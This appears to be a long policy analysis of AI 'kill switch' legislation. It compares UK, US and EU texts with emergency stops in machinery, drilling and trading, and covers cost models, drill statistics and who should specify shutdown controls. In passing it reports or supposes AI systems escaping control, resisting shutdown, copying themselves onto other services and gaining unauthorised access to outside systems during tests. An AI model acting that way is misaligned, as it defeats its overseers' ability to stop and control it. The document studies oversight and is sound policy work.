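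- The compromise poses a catastrophic risk, such as large-scale disruption to essential services or severe harm to human life.

An AI agent that had broken into several water companies' control systems could meet this test, but a model that was merely capable of doing so could not. The clause covers only AI systems available to a substantial number of people in the UK or to essential services, which leaves a gap its drafters may not have intended. If a model escaped from a developer's internal test before release, it would meet neither condition, and the minister could not use the power even if the model was attacking hospitals.

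The clause handles preparation better than scope. Regulations would have to require data-centre operators to install the equipment needed to obey an order, hold regular emergency exercises and have a secure channel for receiving the minister's instructions. The channel needs to be secure because a forged shutdown order would be an effective attack. Before a data centre reopened, its operator would have to report the incident and take steps to prevent another. Breaking these rules would be a crime. The minister would have to report each shutdown order to Parliament within seven days. If the government used its enforcement powers, the High Court could cancel the requirements or award compensation.

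| Question | US order, June 2026 | New Clause 12 |
|---|---|---|
| What must stop | Unlicensed foreign access to two models | A data centre or AI systems in it |
| Which copies count | Those Anthropic supplies | Those in the data centre concerned |
| What triggers the stop | A security concern the letter did not detail | Reasonable grounds to believe a compromise poses a catastrophic risk |
| Who decides | The Commerce Secretary | The Secretary of State |
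| How fast | About 90 minutes | No limit |
| State after the stop | No rule | No rule for services that depend on the system |
| Proof that it works | None | Regular exercises, with details left to regulations |
| Who may restart | Anthropic, once the government lifts the controls | The operator, after reporting and repairs |

### Closing one building

A-Team Insight's *Why an AI ‘Kill Switch’ Is Harder Than It Sounds*, written for the financial technology industry, sets out the main technical objection, which is that companies design important services to survive the loss of a data centre. If a fire or a minister's order closes one site, traffic moves to another and backup systems start.

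Suppose a model runs at four sites, one near London and three abroad, each using 60% of its capacity. If the London site closes, each of the other three takes on a third of London's work and rises to 80%. Users might not notice, and the dangerous model would still be running even though the operator had fully obeyed the order.

A-Team Insight's article accepts that the power could work against a workload concentrated in Britain. Training a large model is one example, because thousands of chips have to exchange results constantly and developers usually keep them close together. Closing the site would stop the run. Even with a saved copy elsewhere, the developer would need to find thousands of free chips before continuing. The power could also stop a model that an attacker was running in a single rented hall. The objection therefore shows that a minister needs other tools as well, and that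 officials should find out where a system runs before closing anything.

The Bill's size thresholds may create another gap. According to Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*, the Bill covers independent data centres with at least 1 megawatt of computing equipment, and data centres that serve only their owner if they have at least 10 megawatts. A server with eight AI chips draws roughly 10 kilowatts. If New Clause 12 used the same thresholds, a company could run 900 such servers for its own use without being covered, although a handful can be enough to run a large model.

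Closing a whole site can also seriously harm others, such as banks whose trading, settlement and risk systems share a building with the AI system that the minister wants to stop. The clause allows a narrower order against the AI system alone, but many data-centre operators only rent out space and power and do not know what their tenants run. A-Team Insight's article argues that a targeted stop needs an inventory of AI systems, a map of what depends on them, and tested procedures for revoking credentials and freezing queued tasks. Without this preparation, officials may have to choose between leaving a dangerous system running and cutting off hundreds of unrelated customers. The regulations on equipment and exercises could require operators and tenants to draw up the dependency map in advance, but the clause does not mention one.

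### What the British government preferred

The Commons debated New Clause 12 on 16 June, four days after the American order. The member for Cowdenbeath and Kirkcaldy cited the order in support of a British kill switch and called the cost of installing one "minimal", without giving a figure (Hansard (2026)). Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science and technology committee, cited the order as evidence that foreign decisions could disrupt British public services, according to Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026).

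Onwurah's concern exposes a weakness in New Clause 12. Lutnick could cut off British users by writing to one American company. A British minister could use the clause to close a data centre in Slough, but not to stop that company's servers in Virginia.

The clause did not enter the Bill. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed a similar power in the House of Lords in September and called it a "vital safety net", as ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* reported. The government resisted, saying that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off". This is true of AI as a whole and of models hosted abroad, but it does not answer the case for stopping one dangerous system in a British data centre.

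The government had already proposed a different kind of stop, aimed at customers. Its Lords amendments, in UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments*, would let ministers direct providers of essential services to stop using a supplier's product, or to disable it, on national security grounds, even if the supplier was outside Britain. Ministers could therefore order a power company to disconnect an AI agent hosted in Virginia, which New Clause 12 could not achieve, but the agent would keep running for everyone else. Each direction would have to set a reasonable period for any action it required, so ministers would decide case by case how quickly providers had to act.

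In October the government tabled a further clause, this time aimed at developers. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, describes powers to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, make them run their own tests and penalise those that refuse. Smith objects that the clause arrived too late for proper scrutiny, and that Britain depends on quick access to foreign models and regulation already delays that access. The powers Smith describes do not include a shutdown order, but if they extend to emergency controls, officials could ask a developer to demonstrate before any emergency that it can stop a model.

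## Why lawmakers require a stop and leave out how it works

The table grades the main cases on the eight questions. "Fixed" means the text, or a technical standard or test procedure behind it, contains an answer that an inspector or a court could apply. "Partly" means it contains only a word such as "promptly", or leaves the answer to a firm or an official. "Open" means it contains no answer. A text that covers both a company's own stop and a government order counts as "fixed" only if its answer applies to both.

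| Case | What stops | Which copies | Trigger | Who decides | How fast | State after | Proof | Restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine emergency stop | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed | Partly | Fixed | Fixed | Partly |
| Blowout preventer before 2010 | Fixed | Fixed | Partly | Fixed | Partly | Fixed | Partly | Open |
| Blowout preventer after the 2016 rule | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed |
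| RTS 6 (EU trading algorithms) | Fixed | Fixed | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| US Market Access Rule | Fixed | Fixed | Partly | Partly | Partly | Open | Partly | Open |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Open | Partly | Partly | Open |
| SB 1047 (California, 2024) | Fixed | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Open |
| California recommendations (2026) | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
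| AI Kill Switch Act (US House) | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Open |
| US order to Anthropic, June 2026 | Fixed | Fixed | Open | Fixed | Fixed | Open | Open | Partly |
| New Clause 12 (UK) | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed | Open | Open | Partly | Partly |

Some of these grades are debatable, but changing a few would not alter the pattern. Article 14, SB 1047, the California recommendations and the AI Kill Switch Act would all require AI companies to be able to stop their systems. Together, these four texts fix only one of 32 possible answers, SB 1047's definition of a full shutdown. The June 2026 order and New Clause 12 concern a government's power to stop a system, and they are much firmer on what must stop, which copies count and who decides. Lawmakers and officials have described their own powers more exactly than the controls those powers depend on. No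 AI text sets a drill with a pass mark, and the only deadline in minutes came with an order to a single company.

### Limited knowledge, fast change and neutral wording

Gluck and Bressman (2013), in *Statutory Interpretation from the Inside*, surveyed congressional staff who draft US statutes. According to a review in the online law journal Jotwell, the staff gave these reasons for leaving a statute ambiguous: the need for consensus (99%), the complexity of the issue (93%), lack of time (92%) and a wish to leave the decision to an agency (91%). Because nearly all of them agreed with every reason, the percentages don't show which matters most. The kill-switch cases allow a sharper test of these reasons, because a good explanation has to account for which questions lawmakers left open.

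One explanation is that regulators know less than the firms they regulate. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, assume that regulators of the most capable AI systems have limited expertise and information, and that they can judge a company's safety practice better than they can write one. The AI Kill Switch Act fits this explanation well, since it would have a cybersecurity agency specify controls for systems that the agency doesn't run. The offshore rules before 2010 don't fit, because the regulator prescribed no test even though two engineering studies it had commissioned showed how badly shear rams performed on modern pipe. Limited expertise also doesn't explain leaving out who may restart an AI system, since a regulator can write that rule without understanding neural networks.

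A second explanation is that lawmakers leave out details that new technology would make obsolete, but this fits SB 1047 poorly. Rules do become outdated. The standard test for shear rams, for example, stayed the same while drill pipe got stronger. A kill-switch law written with chatbots in mind might have required developers to close the API within five minutes, which would have missed agents that keep working with credentials they already hold. But SB 1047 sets thresholds of 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost, which are among the numbers in AI policy most likely to become outdated, and its only time limit for a shutdown is the word "promptly". A legislature worried about outdated numbers should have left out the thresholds first. A deadline for stopping a model's output would probably stay useful longer than either threshold, because it doesn't depend on how the developer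 built or trained the model.

Lawmakers may also want to avoid favouring one design. A statute that required a switch in every data centre would suit a developer that owns its buildings and burden one that rents servers from three cloud companies. ESMA avoided this by letting European trading firms use whatever switches suited their systems, so long as one decision could trigger them all. Yet the 45-second limit for subsea rams and Norway's limit of one failure in 100 attempts both apply to every make of preventer. A rule that requires a measurable result can be neutral between designs, though never perfectly, since a developer with one data centre will meet a 15-minute deadline more easily than one with thirty.

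### Votes, delegation and public alarm

Vague wording can also win votes. Grundfest (2002), in *Statutes with multiple personality disorders*, argues that legislators with opposing views can each claim to have prevailed if a statute credibly supports both readings. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the same mechanism and adds that it leaves the work of interpreting the text for later and may make the law hard to enforce. The AI Kill Switch Act never defines "shut down". A member of Congress worried about business can read it as closing accounts, while a colleague worried about escaped models can read it as cutting power to the servers. This makes the bill easier to support, though there is no evidence that the sponsors left the term undefined for this reason.

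Leaving a mandate open-ended can also provoke opposition. Senator Paul blocked Senator Kennedy's bill because it was extremely open-ended, asking whether doctors would need kill switches. By contrast, later amendments narrowed the shutdown duty in SB 1047, which passed both houses before the governor vetoed it.

Opponents seem to fight hardest over which companies a law covers, because a company below the threshold has no further reason to object. Few people outside the covered companies have a stake in how quickly a company must act when the law says "promptly." That would explain why AI bills set exact thresholds but don't specify exactly what covered companies must do.

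The explanation that the most texts support is that lawmakers put off deciding how the stop must work. The AI Kill Switch Act gives the Department of Homeland Security 90 days to write its rule, and California's recommendations leave the standards for later. The EU's AI Act leaves much of its detail to technical standards and codes of practice. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that lawmakers added general-purpose AI late in the drafting, which left those provisions relatively underspecified. Formal standard-setting was too slow, so the legislature provided for a code of practice.

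Delegating the details to a later body produces a specification only if somebody at the end of the chain has to commit to one. The later body may be late, as *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) notes of the Act's harmonised standards, or it may finish on time and still leave out the details. RTS 6 is the detailed regulation under a broader European directive, and the people who wrote it knew trading systems well, but its time limit for cancelling orders is "immediately", and the firm writes the policy on when to use the switch. The chain for machine emergency stops is just as long, but at the end of it the manufacturer measures the stopping time and puts it on file, where an inspector can check it.

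Finally, lawmakers can respond to public alarm by requiring a visible control, whether or not it works. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reported that the bill came days after OpenAI disclosed its "unprecedented" incident. The alarm may have influenced the bill's launch more than its wording, because the draft on the sponsor's website is dated 13 July, ten days before the bill was introduced. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu did promise more in its publicity than the text requires. It announced that the bill would require developers to be able to throttle, or slow down, their systems, but in the text throttling is only something for the Secretary to consider.

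The Deepwater Horizon accident caused far greater alarm and led to some of the most detailed requirements in the table. Investigators had recovered the blowout preventer and could show which wire and which blade had failed. OpenAI's models moved around the internet for four days and nobody pressed a switch, so there was no failed control to examine. After an alarming incident, lawmakers seem to specify how a control must work if investigators can show what went wrong with the last one, and otherwise require only that a control exist.

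The explanations based on knowledge, change and neutrality explain well why lawmakers don't prescribe a design, but not why they leave out deadlines, drills and rules on restarting, which they could have written without choosing a design. Postponement and the politics of scope explain those gaps better.

### When a precise rule pays

Leaving a law vague can also be the cheaper choice. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, compares laws whose content lawmakers settle in advance, such as a speed limit, with laws that get their content only after somebody has acted, such as a duty to drive carefully. Lawyers call the second kind "standards", but they have nothing to do with technical standards, so "vague duty" is a clearer name here. A precise rule costs more to write, because somebody has to find out beforehand what the right answer is. A vague duty costs more to apply, because every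 firm, inspector and judge has to work out the answer again. In its simplest form, the precise rule pays when

D < N × s

where D is the extra cost of drafting the precise rule, N is the number of times anyone has to apply the law, and s is the saving on each occasion.

In an illustrative case, twenty engineers and lawyers spend two years writing a shutdown specification, at $300,000 a year each, so D is $12 million. The law covers five frontier developers. Each checks its own compliance once a year, and a regulator checks each of them once a year, so the rule is applied ten times a year. The specification lasts five years before it needs rewriting, so N is 50. If precise wording saves $100,000 of legal and engineering time per application, it saves $5 million in total. That is less than D, so the vague duty is cheaper. The precise rule would break even at 12 developers.

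Suppose that 10,000 machine makers each design one new model a year, and that a precise rule for the emergency stop saves them $2,000 a model. Over five years the rule saves $100 million, far more than the same $12 million drafting cost. This may partly explain why emergency stops have detailed standards and frontier models do not.

The simple formula counts only the cost of writing and applying the law. Kaplow also argues that people's conduct is more likely to match a rule they can read in advance than a duty that gets its content afterwards. For a kill switch, that difference decides whether the system stops. Adding it gives

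D < N × s + E × f × L

where E is the expected number of emergencies during the life of the rule, f is the amount by which the precise rule lowers the chance that a shutdown fails, and L is the extra harm when one does fail.

Suppose each developer has a 2% chance a year of an emergency that calls for a full shutdown. Over five developers and five years, the expected number of emergencies, E, is 0.5. If the shutdown fails 30% of the time under a vague duty and 10% under a precise one, the difference, f, is 0.2. If each failure causes $1 billion of extra harm, the new term is 0.5 × 0.2 × $1 billion, or $100 million. Together with the $5 million saved on paperwork, that far exceeds the drafting cost, so the answer reverses to favor the precise duty.

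With the other numbers unchanged, the precise rule breaks even when a failed shutdown costs $70 million, so the result doesn't depend on assuming a catastrophe. Knight Capital lost more than six times that amount in 45 minutes. A more serious objection is that precise rules may cause needless shutdowns, since a firm with a strict deadline will sometimes shut its system down before investigating. If the rule led to two extra false alarms costing customers $40 million each, its net benefit would fall from $93 million to $13 million.

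Nobody knows the values of E and f, so a lawmaker who doubts that emergencies will happen can set E near zero and get the first answer again. The agency also has an incentive to favor that answer, because it pays the $12 million now, from its own budget, while a failed shutdown would harm other people later.

Kaplow separates when a law gets its content from how detailed it is. A precise rule can be short. "No output within 15 minutes of the command" is as definite as a forty-page specification, although somebody still has to find out whether 15 minutes is the right number.

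### Why courts are unlikely to supply the detail

Vague duties often become clearer as courts decide cases. Judges have ruled on so many road accident cases that a lawyer can say fairly exactly what careful driving means. A kill-switch requirement would lead to hardly any cases. On the illustrative figures above, the five developers would face one emergency every ten years and one failed shutdown about every 33 years. Even if every failure led to a judgment, the first ruling on "promptly" could come a generation after the statute and concern models that no longer exist.

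Many failures would never lead to a court ruling. Knight Capital agreed to its penalty, so no judge had to decide when a firm must disconnect a faulty system. Citigroup's fines concerned its preventive controls and monitoring, and did not clarify the meaning of "immediately". Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a company could challenge an emergency order in the federal appeals court in Washington, but the court would decide whether the Secretary had grounds for the order and might not consider the quality of the company's shutdown control.

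Other companies would learn little from the cases that do arise. Under the text in the U.S. House of Representatives, federal, state and local disclosure laws would not apply to the non-public information that companies submit. There is good reason for this, since a description of a shutdown control would help an attacker disable it. But it also means that a rival developer could repeat a mistake the department had already seen.

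Agencies can interpret a statute through rules and published guidance, without waiting for a lawsuit. The drafters whom Gluck and Bressman surveyed knew this, and 58% of them said Chevron played a role in their drafting. Under the Chevron doctrine, courts deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended the doctrine in 2024, so an agency that relies on an undefined word now runs a greater risk that a judge will read it differently. The AI Kill Switch Act partly avoids this risk by expressly ordering the Secretary to make rules.

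Judges are even more careful with vague laws when the penalties are heavy. In American criminal cases, courts can refuse to enforce a law that gives people too little guidance. The House bill's penalties are civil, but a company facing $20 million a day would certainly argue that it had no fair warning of what "as soon as practicable" required.

### How firms come to define the law

If legislators, agencies and courts all fail to define what a law requires, the regulated firms will define it. The sociologist Lauren Edelman traced how this happened with American employment law. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but did not clearly define the term, as Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law* explains in its summary of Edelman's early research. Employers responded with visible measures: equal-opportunity offices, grievance procedures and anti-harassment policies.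 Personnel managers and lawyers spread these from firm to firm until they looked like the normal way to obey the law. Judges then began to treat them as evidence that an employer had complied. Edelman calls this process legal endogeneity, meaning that the content of the law comes from the organisations it is supposed to govern.

*When organizations rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) tested the theory on a random sample of 1,024 federal opinions from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges increasingly inferred fair treatment from the mere presence of such structures. *When "Best Practices" Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) used the same data to measure how this affected who won. It counted deference only when a judge relied on a policy or office without seriously examining whether it worked. It found no deference in the federal appeals courts before 1980, but by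 the mid-1990s deference appeared in almost 30% of their cases.

Each structure that a judge accepted without examining it cut the employee's odds of even a partial victory by about two-thirds, which would reduce an even chance to about one in four. A structure that the judge had examined and found adequate cut the odds by about 70%, so an unexamined one helped the employer almost as much. In one case, the policy required a woman to report harassment to her supervisor, the man she accused. The court acknowledged the defect but ruled for the employer, writing that "any reasonable policy will do".

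The study is observational, and judges may defer more readily when the employee's case is weak for other reasons. Krieger and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared opinions by the same judge, so differences between lenient and strict judges can't explain it, though differences between cases still could.

Reviewers of *Working Law* (Edelman, 2016) identify three conditions that contribute to this kind of symbolic compliance: an ambiguous law, no clear measure of results, and legal intermediaries who advise firms on what the law means. A bare kill-switch duty meets the first two, and the third will follow as soon as firms ask their lawyers what to do. One developer might write a shutdown policy, appoint a shutdown officer and hold a yearly meeting to talk through an imaginary emergency. A consultancy could then sell this as a template to other developers. If a shutdown failed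 five years later and the regulator asked whether the company had done what a responsible developer does, the company could point to the same policy, officer and meeting minutes that other developers have. Under the House bill, the Secretary would have to consider "good-faith efforts" when setting a penalty, and these documents would be the obvious evidence.

*Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024) applies the theory to AI companies and concludes that AI policy is already subject to legal endogeneity. It studies the work of ethics staff, but shutdown controls are easier to check. A judge has to infer whether an employer discriminated, while anyone with access can see whether a server has stopped. Paper compliance with a kill-switch law is therefore easier to expose than paper compliance with discrimination law, provided somebody has the right to test the control.

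Krieger and colleagues cite evidence from employment research that agreements setting hiring and promotion goals with timetables increased the number of women and minority managers when the government held employers accountable for them. Many common measures, such as diversity training, did little for women and minorities. For a shutdown control, the nearest equivalent to these agreements is a drill with a deadline and a pass mark.

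### Incompatible controls and inspections without a pass mark

If each firm designs its own shutdown control, the controls will also be incompatible. For example, a bank might run agents on models from three developers. When the first developer stops its model, requests return an error and the bank's agents keep retrying. The second developer's service returns an empty answer, which an agent checking payments for fraud interprets as no fraud found. The third sends a warning that gives agents two minutes to finish or cancel their tasks. The bank has to write and test a separate response to each, and a mistake in handling the empty answer could let fraudulent payments through.

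Cloud companies would face the same work on a larger scale. If five developers each run their models on three cloud platforms, and every pair agrees on its own stop procedure, engineers must build and rehearse 15 procedures. With a common format for the stop command and its confirmation, each of the eight companies could build its part once. Machine makers already share such a convention, the red stop button on a yellow background. Variety does have one advantage, because a flaw in one developer's control may not affect the others. A shared message format would preserve much of that advantage, since each company could still design the system behind it differently.

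A law that requires a shutdown control without specifying how it must work limits regulators most when they inspect before an accident. A regulator could fine a developer that had no way to stop inference. But if the statute requires only that the capability exist, the regulator could not show that a control was unlawful because it took two days in a drill. The House bill lets the Attorney General sue over a violation that is "about to occur", but a judge would first have to know what counts as a violation. Unless the Secretary's rule specifies how the control must perform, enforcement before harm can therefore miss a firm whose control works poorly.

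*Regulating AI Agents* raises a related concern about the EU, where the standards for high-risk systems and the code of practice both leave providers considerable discretion, and the existing standards don't yet reflect the particular features of agents. An authority that wanted to challenge a provider's stop for an agent would have little to compare it with.

### The case against early precision

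Many people who want strong regulation of AI would leave the details out for now. Schuett and colleagues recommend starting mainly with broad principles and moving towards specific rules as regulators learn. They concede that specific rules give developers more certainty and are easier to enforce. But they worry that such rules quickly become outdated and encourage box-ticking, which is especially harmful while safety practices are new and nobody knows which will work.

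A bad specification can be worse than none. A law might require every developer to install a particular switch that closes the API, and engineers might later find that agents respond to the sudden loss of service by starting copies of themselves on another company's model. Developers would still have to keep the switch, inspectors would keep passing it, and a firm that replaced it with something better would be breaking the law. In the worked example, if the precise rule raised the chance of a failed shutdown from 30% to 35%, the expected harm would grow by $25 million. After adding the drafting cost and subtracting the saving on paperwork, society would be $32 million worse off than under the vague duty.

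This argument is strong for the mechanism and for the list of things that must stop, because both depend on how developers build and host their systems. It is weaker for a deadline, which a regulator can set generously and tighten after a year of drills. It barely applies to a duty to run drills or a rule on who may authorise a restart, because lawmakers could have put either into any of the AI texts without prescribing a design.

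Schuett and colleagues also based their 2024 advice partly on the assumption that many safety practices were still at an early stage, and companies have gained experience since then. OpenAI, for example, now has a 30-minute limit for deciding whether an alert is false. Lawmakers who want to set a time limit can start from that figure, although it may not suit other companies' monitoring.

The advice to begin with principles was conditional on regulators and third parties closely overseeing how developers comply, and on governments urgently building the capacity for that oversight. Kill-switch laws have mostly kept their requirements vague without meeting these conditions. The EU's AI Act relies heavily on providers of high-risk systems to assess themselves, and the House bill requires a government check only after an emergency order. California's recommendations come closest to the full advice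 because they would place third-party testers within the companies while the state works out its standards.

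## Who should write the specification

If a statute requires a shutdown control without specifying how it must work, someone else has to supply the details. Developers could write their own specifications for a regulator to review. The regulator could set a measurable result that the control must achieve, or prescribe its design. A standards body could draft a technical standard, or licensed private verifiers could write tests for a publicly set goal. These groups differ in what they know about AI systems and in how much a strict specification would burden them.

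### Plans written by developers

Developers know their own systems better than any official does. Coglianese and Lazer (2003) start from this advantage in *Management-Based Regulation* and argue that the case for a management-based rule is strongest where firms differ widely or change quickly, so that no single design suits them all, and where the government can't cheaply measure the results. If it can, a performance-based rule becomes practical.

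A regulator can easily measure part of a shutdown's result by timing how long the servers take to stop producing output, even though frontier developers host their models differently and any of them may change its hosting within a year. It can't measure in advance how much harm a stop would prevent, or whether staff would give the command in time. By Coglianese and Lazer's reasoning, the developer's plan should cover those harder matters but not the time the servers take.

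US food-safety rules show what a serious plan involves. Under regulations issued in 1996, meat and poultry processors must identify the points where they can control contamination, set a limit for each, monitor it, and decide in advance what to do when a reading exceeds the limit. Government inspectors can read the plan and records and take their own samples. An AI developer could similarly list the points where a stop command might fail, such as its routing software or a partner's servers, set a time limit for each, and record every drill that exceeds it.

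A firm that knows how to make a control work may still have no reason to pay for it. Coglianese and Lazer model the firm's choice in two stages. It decides whether to write a plan, and later whether to carry it out. It will carry the plan out only if

M > −P

where M is the firm's net gain from doing so, which is negative if the plan costs more than it saves, and P is the expected penalty for leaving the plan on paper. Suppose a working shutdown control costs a developer $6 million more than it saves. If the regulator has a 10% chance of discovering that the control exists only on paper, and the fine is $20 million, P is $2 million and the developer does better to leave the plan in a drawer. The regulator would have to raise the chance of discovery above 30% or the fine above $60 million. Massachusetts has a law that requires heavy users of toxic chemicals to write plans for using less, but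 does not require them to follow the plans, which sets P at zero.

The record of such rules is mixed. Coglianese and Nash concluded in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance* that these rules can help but are too unreliable to be society's main approach to environmental protection. AI companies' safety plans also have a mixed record. In July 2025, the French nonprofit SaferAI scored the companies' published frameworks on 65 criteria. Its chief executive told Semafor that the companies had not written their plans down at first, and that many were still far from adequate (*AI risk management practices are severely lacking*, 2025). Meta had overtaken Google DeepMind in the nine months since the previous scoring, so firms can improve their plans quickly, though the scores mostly measured what the companies had written.

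### The White House accord

The US government has so far preferred to let developers set their own controls. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes it as a light approach that the president called "self-policing". The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump called it morally binding, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

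The companies agreed to four layers of control: monitoring their models' capabilities and behaviour, having an internal team check that monitoring, bringing in an outside auditor or evaluator, and having an independent committee of the board oversee the rest. None of these layers explicitly includes a way to shut a model down. A company could count a kill switch among its internal controls, but the outside auditor would assess whether it was "operating as intended", a phrase quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. Because the company decides what is intended, Alder, the hypothetical firm whose plan allowed three working days for a shutdown, would pass if its switch worked within that time.

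The accord also names no common auditor or single testing method, as Kumari points out in *US AI accord*. On 3 December the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and committed to minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. An auditor who starts on time could therefore work for a month before there are minimum standards to audit against, and each company may still write its own standards.

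### What outsiders found in one developer's self-assessment

Anthropic publishes reports on the risks from its own models and has let METR, a nonprofit evaluator, review several of these reports. In May 2026, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. But it found that the evidence in Anthropic's report was not enough to establish this, and it based its conclusion partly on its own later tests.

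Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, reached a similar verdict on the August report. They thought the risk was probably low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, but called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR staff wrote this review using only the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed it or redacted any part, though it redacted nothing. Two weeks later, METR published *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for which it had seen far more internal data. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but added that the models of 15 July might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

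These reviews assess risk reports, not shutdown controls, and cover only one company, which volunteered for them. They are still relevant to whether a regulator can rely on a firm's own documents. METR mostly agreed with Anthropic's conclusions but could not have done so on the company's evidence alone. A regulator assessing a firm's claim that its shutdown control works would be in the same position.

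Preparing material for an outside review can also uncover problems before the reviewer reads anything. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests, after searching about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a set of transcripts, which staff found in August while collecting material for METR. The set contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

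Staff can make the same mistake with a shutdown control by running shutdown drills on every server on an incomplete list. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a safeguard that did not cover all of Anthropic's traffic. It also reports that Anthropic had Claude review a draft of a risk report, and that Claude began by declaring its conflict of interest. The conflict would be sharper if a developer used its model to review the specification for shutting that model down.

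### A measurable result, and New Zealand's leaky buildings

A regulator could avoid relying on the developer's plan by setting a result, such as "all output stops within 15 minutes of a stop command", and leaving the method open. This approach suits an industry whose technology changes every year. New Zealand's building code shows the risk of setting a result without ensuring that anyone can check whether a firm has achieved it.

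New Zealand replaced its prescriptive building rules with a performance-based code on 1 January 1993. Builders could use "alternative solutions" if tests, expert advice or comparison with approved documents showed that these met the code. Layton's *Regulating the Building Industry* describes how a Mediterranean style of house became popular from the mid-1990s, with no eaves and a continuous outer skin of plaster or fibre cement over a timber frame. Many of these houses had no gap behind the skin for water to drain away, and from 1995 builders often used untreated timber. Wind drove rain into the joints, the water stayed there, and the frames rotted.

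PricewaterhouseCoopers estimated that between 22,000 and 89,000 homes were affected. Its central estimate was 42,000 homes and NZ$11.3 billion in repairs and related costs, or about NZ$270,000 a home. *Weathertight buildings* (Zuccollo and Hensen, 2012) notes that many people regard the affair as the standard example of how not to introduce performance-based regulation.

Defenders of the code blame the inspections. According to Building Today, "Not one leaky building complied with the New Zealand Building Code". MBIE's *Weathertight homes*, the government's account, agrees that the houses broke the code and attributes the crisis to several causes acting together. If the defenders are right, the code required the right result, but the inspections were too weak to detect that builders had missed it. This defense gives little reason to copy the approach, because a rule that sets only a result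 depends entirely on inspection.

Responsibility for checking was also unclear. A government review found in 2009 that many designers thought complying with the code was the builder's job, while builders thought it was the council's. When homeowners sued, the other firms involved had often gone out of business, so the councils paid. According to vLex's *The BIA and leaky buildings*, the national regulator approved one council's inspection methods in 1995 and severely criticised them in 2003, yet it bore little or no legal liability. The political scientist Peter May, who studied the crisis in 2003, saw it above all as a failure of accountability. *Weathertight buildings and performance based regulation* adds that local authorities had only weak ways of sharing what they learned, so a fault that one council discovered could keep spreading elsewhere.

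Layton points out that the NZ$11.3 billion falls to about NZ$5.6 billion in 1991 prices, and that a fair measure of what the change of rules cost the country would subtract the costs that would have arisen under the old rules. He does not rule out that the change brought a net benefit. When New Zealand replaced the new rules in 2004, it kept a performance-based approach, though a more conservative one, according to *Enhancing Performance-Based Regulation*.

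### How many drills it takes to prove a result

Faults in a shutdown control can go unnoticed until an emergency. A developer can run drills to find them earlier, but it takes many successful drills to prove that a control is reliable.

If a control fails with probability p, and each drill is independent of the others, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians often use a 95% upper bound, which here is the highest failure rate that would still produce such a run at least 5% of the time. It is the value of p for which

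(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

One successful drill rules out only failure rates above 95%, because a control that fails 19 times out of 20 would still pass a single drill 5% of the time.

| Drills in a row without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 4 | 53% |
| 12 | 22% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Norway's guideline for blowout preventers requires fewer than 1 failure in 100 when a crew closes the preventer around the pipe. To show that an AI shutdown is as reliable, a developer would need about 299 drills without a failure. That would take 75 years of quarterly drills, nearly six years of weekly drills or ten months of daily drills. A single failure would raise the number of drills needed to 473.

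A strict pass mark can also fail good controls. A control that fails once in 1,000 attempts, a tenth of the permitted rate, has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 299 drills. Fining a developer for one failed drill would often punish a sound control, and would encourage developers to drill as little as the law allowed. A better rule would require developers to report and repair faults, and fine them only for concealing failures or missing drills.

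Developers can collect much of the evidence quickly by testing one group of servers at a time. A company with 400 groups could drill ten a day and finish 299 drills in a month. But these drills would not be fully independent, because the same command system controls every group and a fault in it could stop them all from responding on the same day. The count should also restart after a major change to the software. Even a perfect record under ordinary conditions would be little evidence that the control works on a model that resists shutdown. The regulator therefore needs frequent drills on parts of the system, a few on the whole system, and deliberate attempts to make the shutdown fail.

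### A prescribed design

If the regulator prescribes the design, a developer knows exactly what to build and an inspector can check it without running 299 drills. Prescription works best when an industry's firms use similar, stable technology. Otherwise, Coglianese and Lazer warn, the rule requires too much of some firms and too little of others, and gives none of them a reason to look for a better method. Frontier AI systems differ from one another and change quickly, so a prescribed switch could soon be obsolete.

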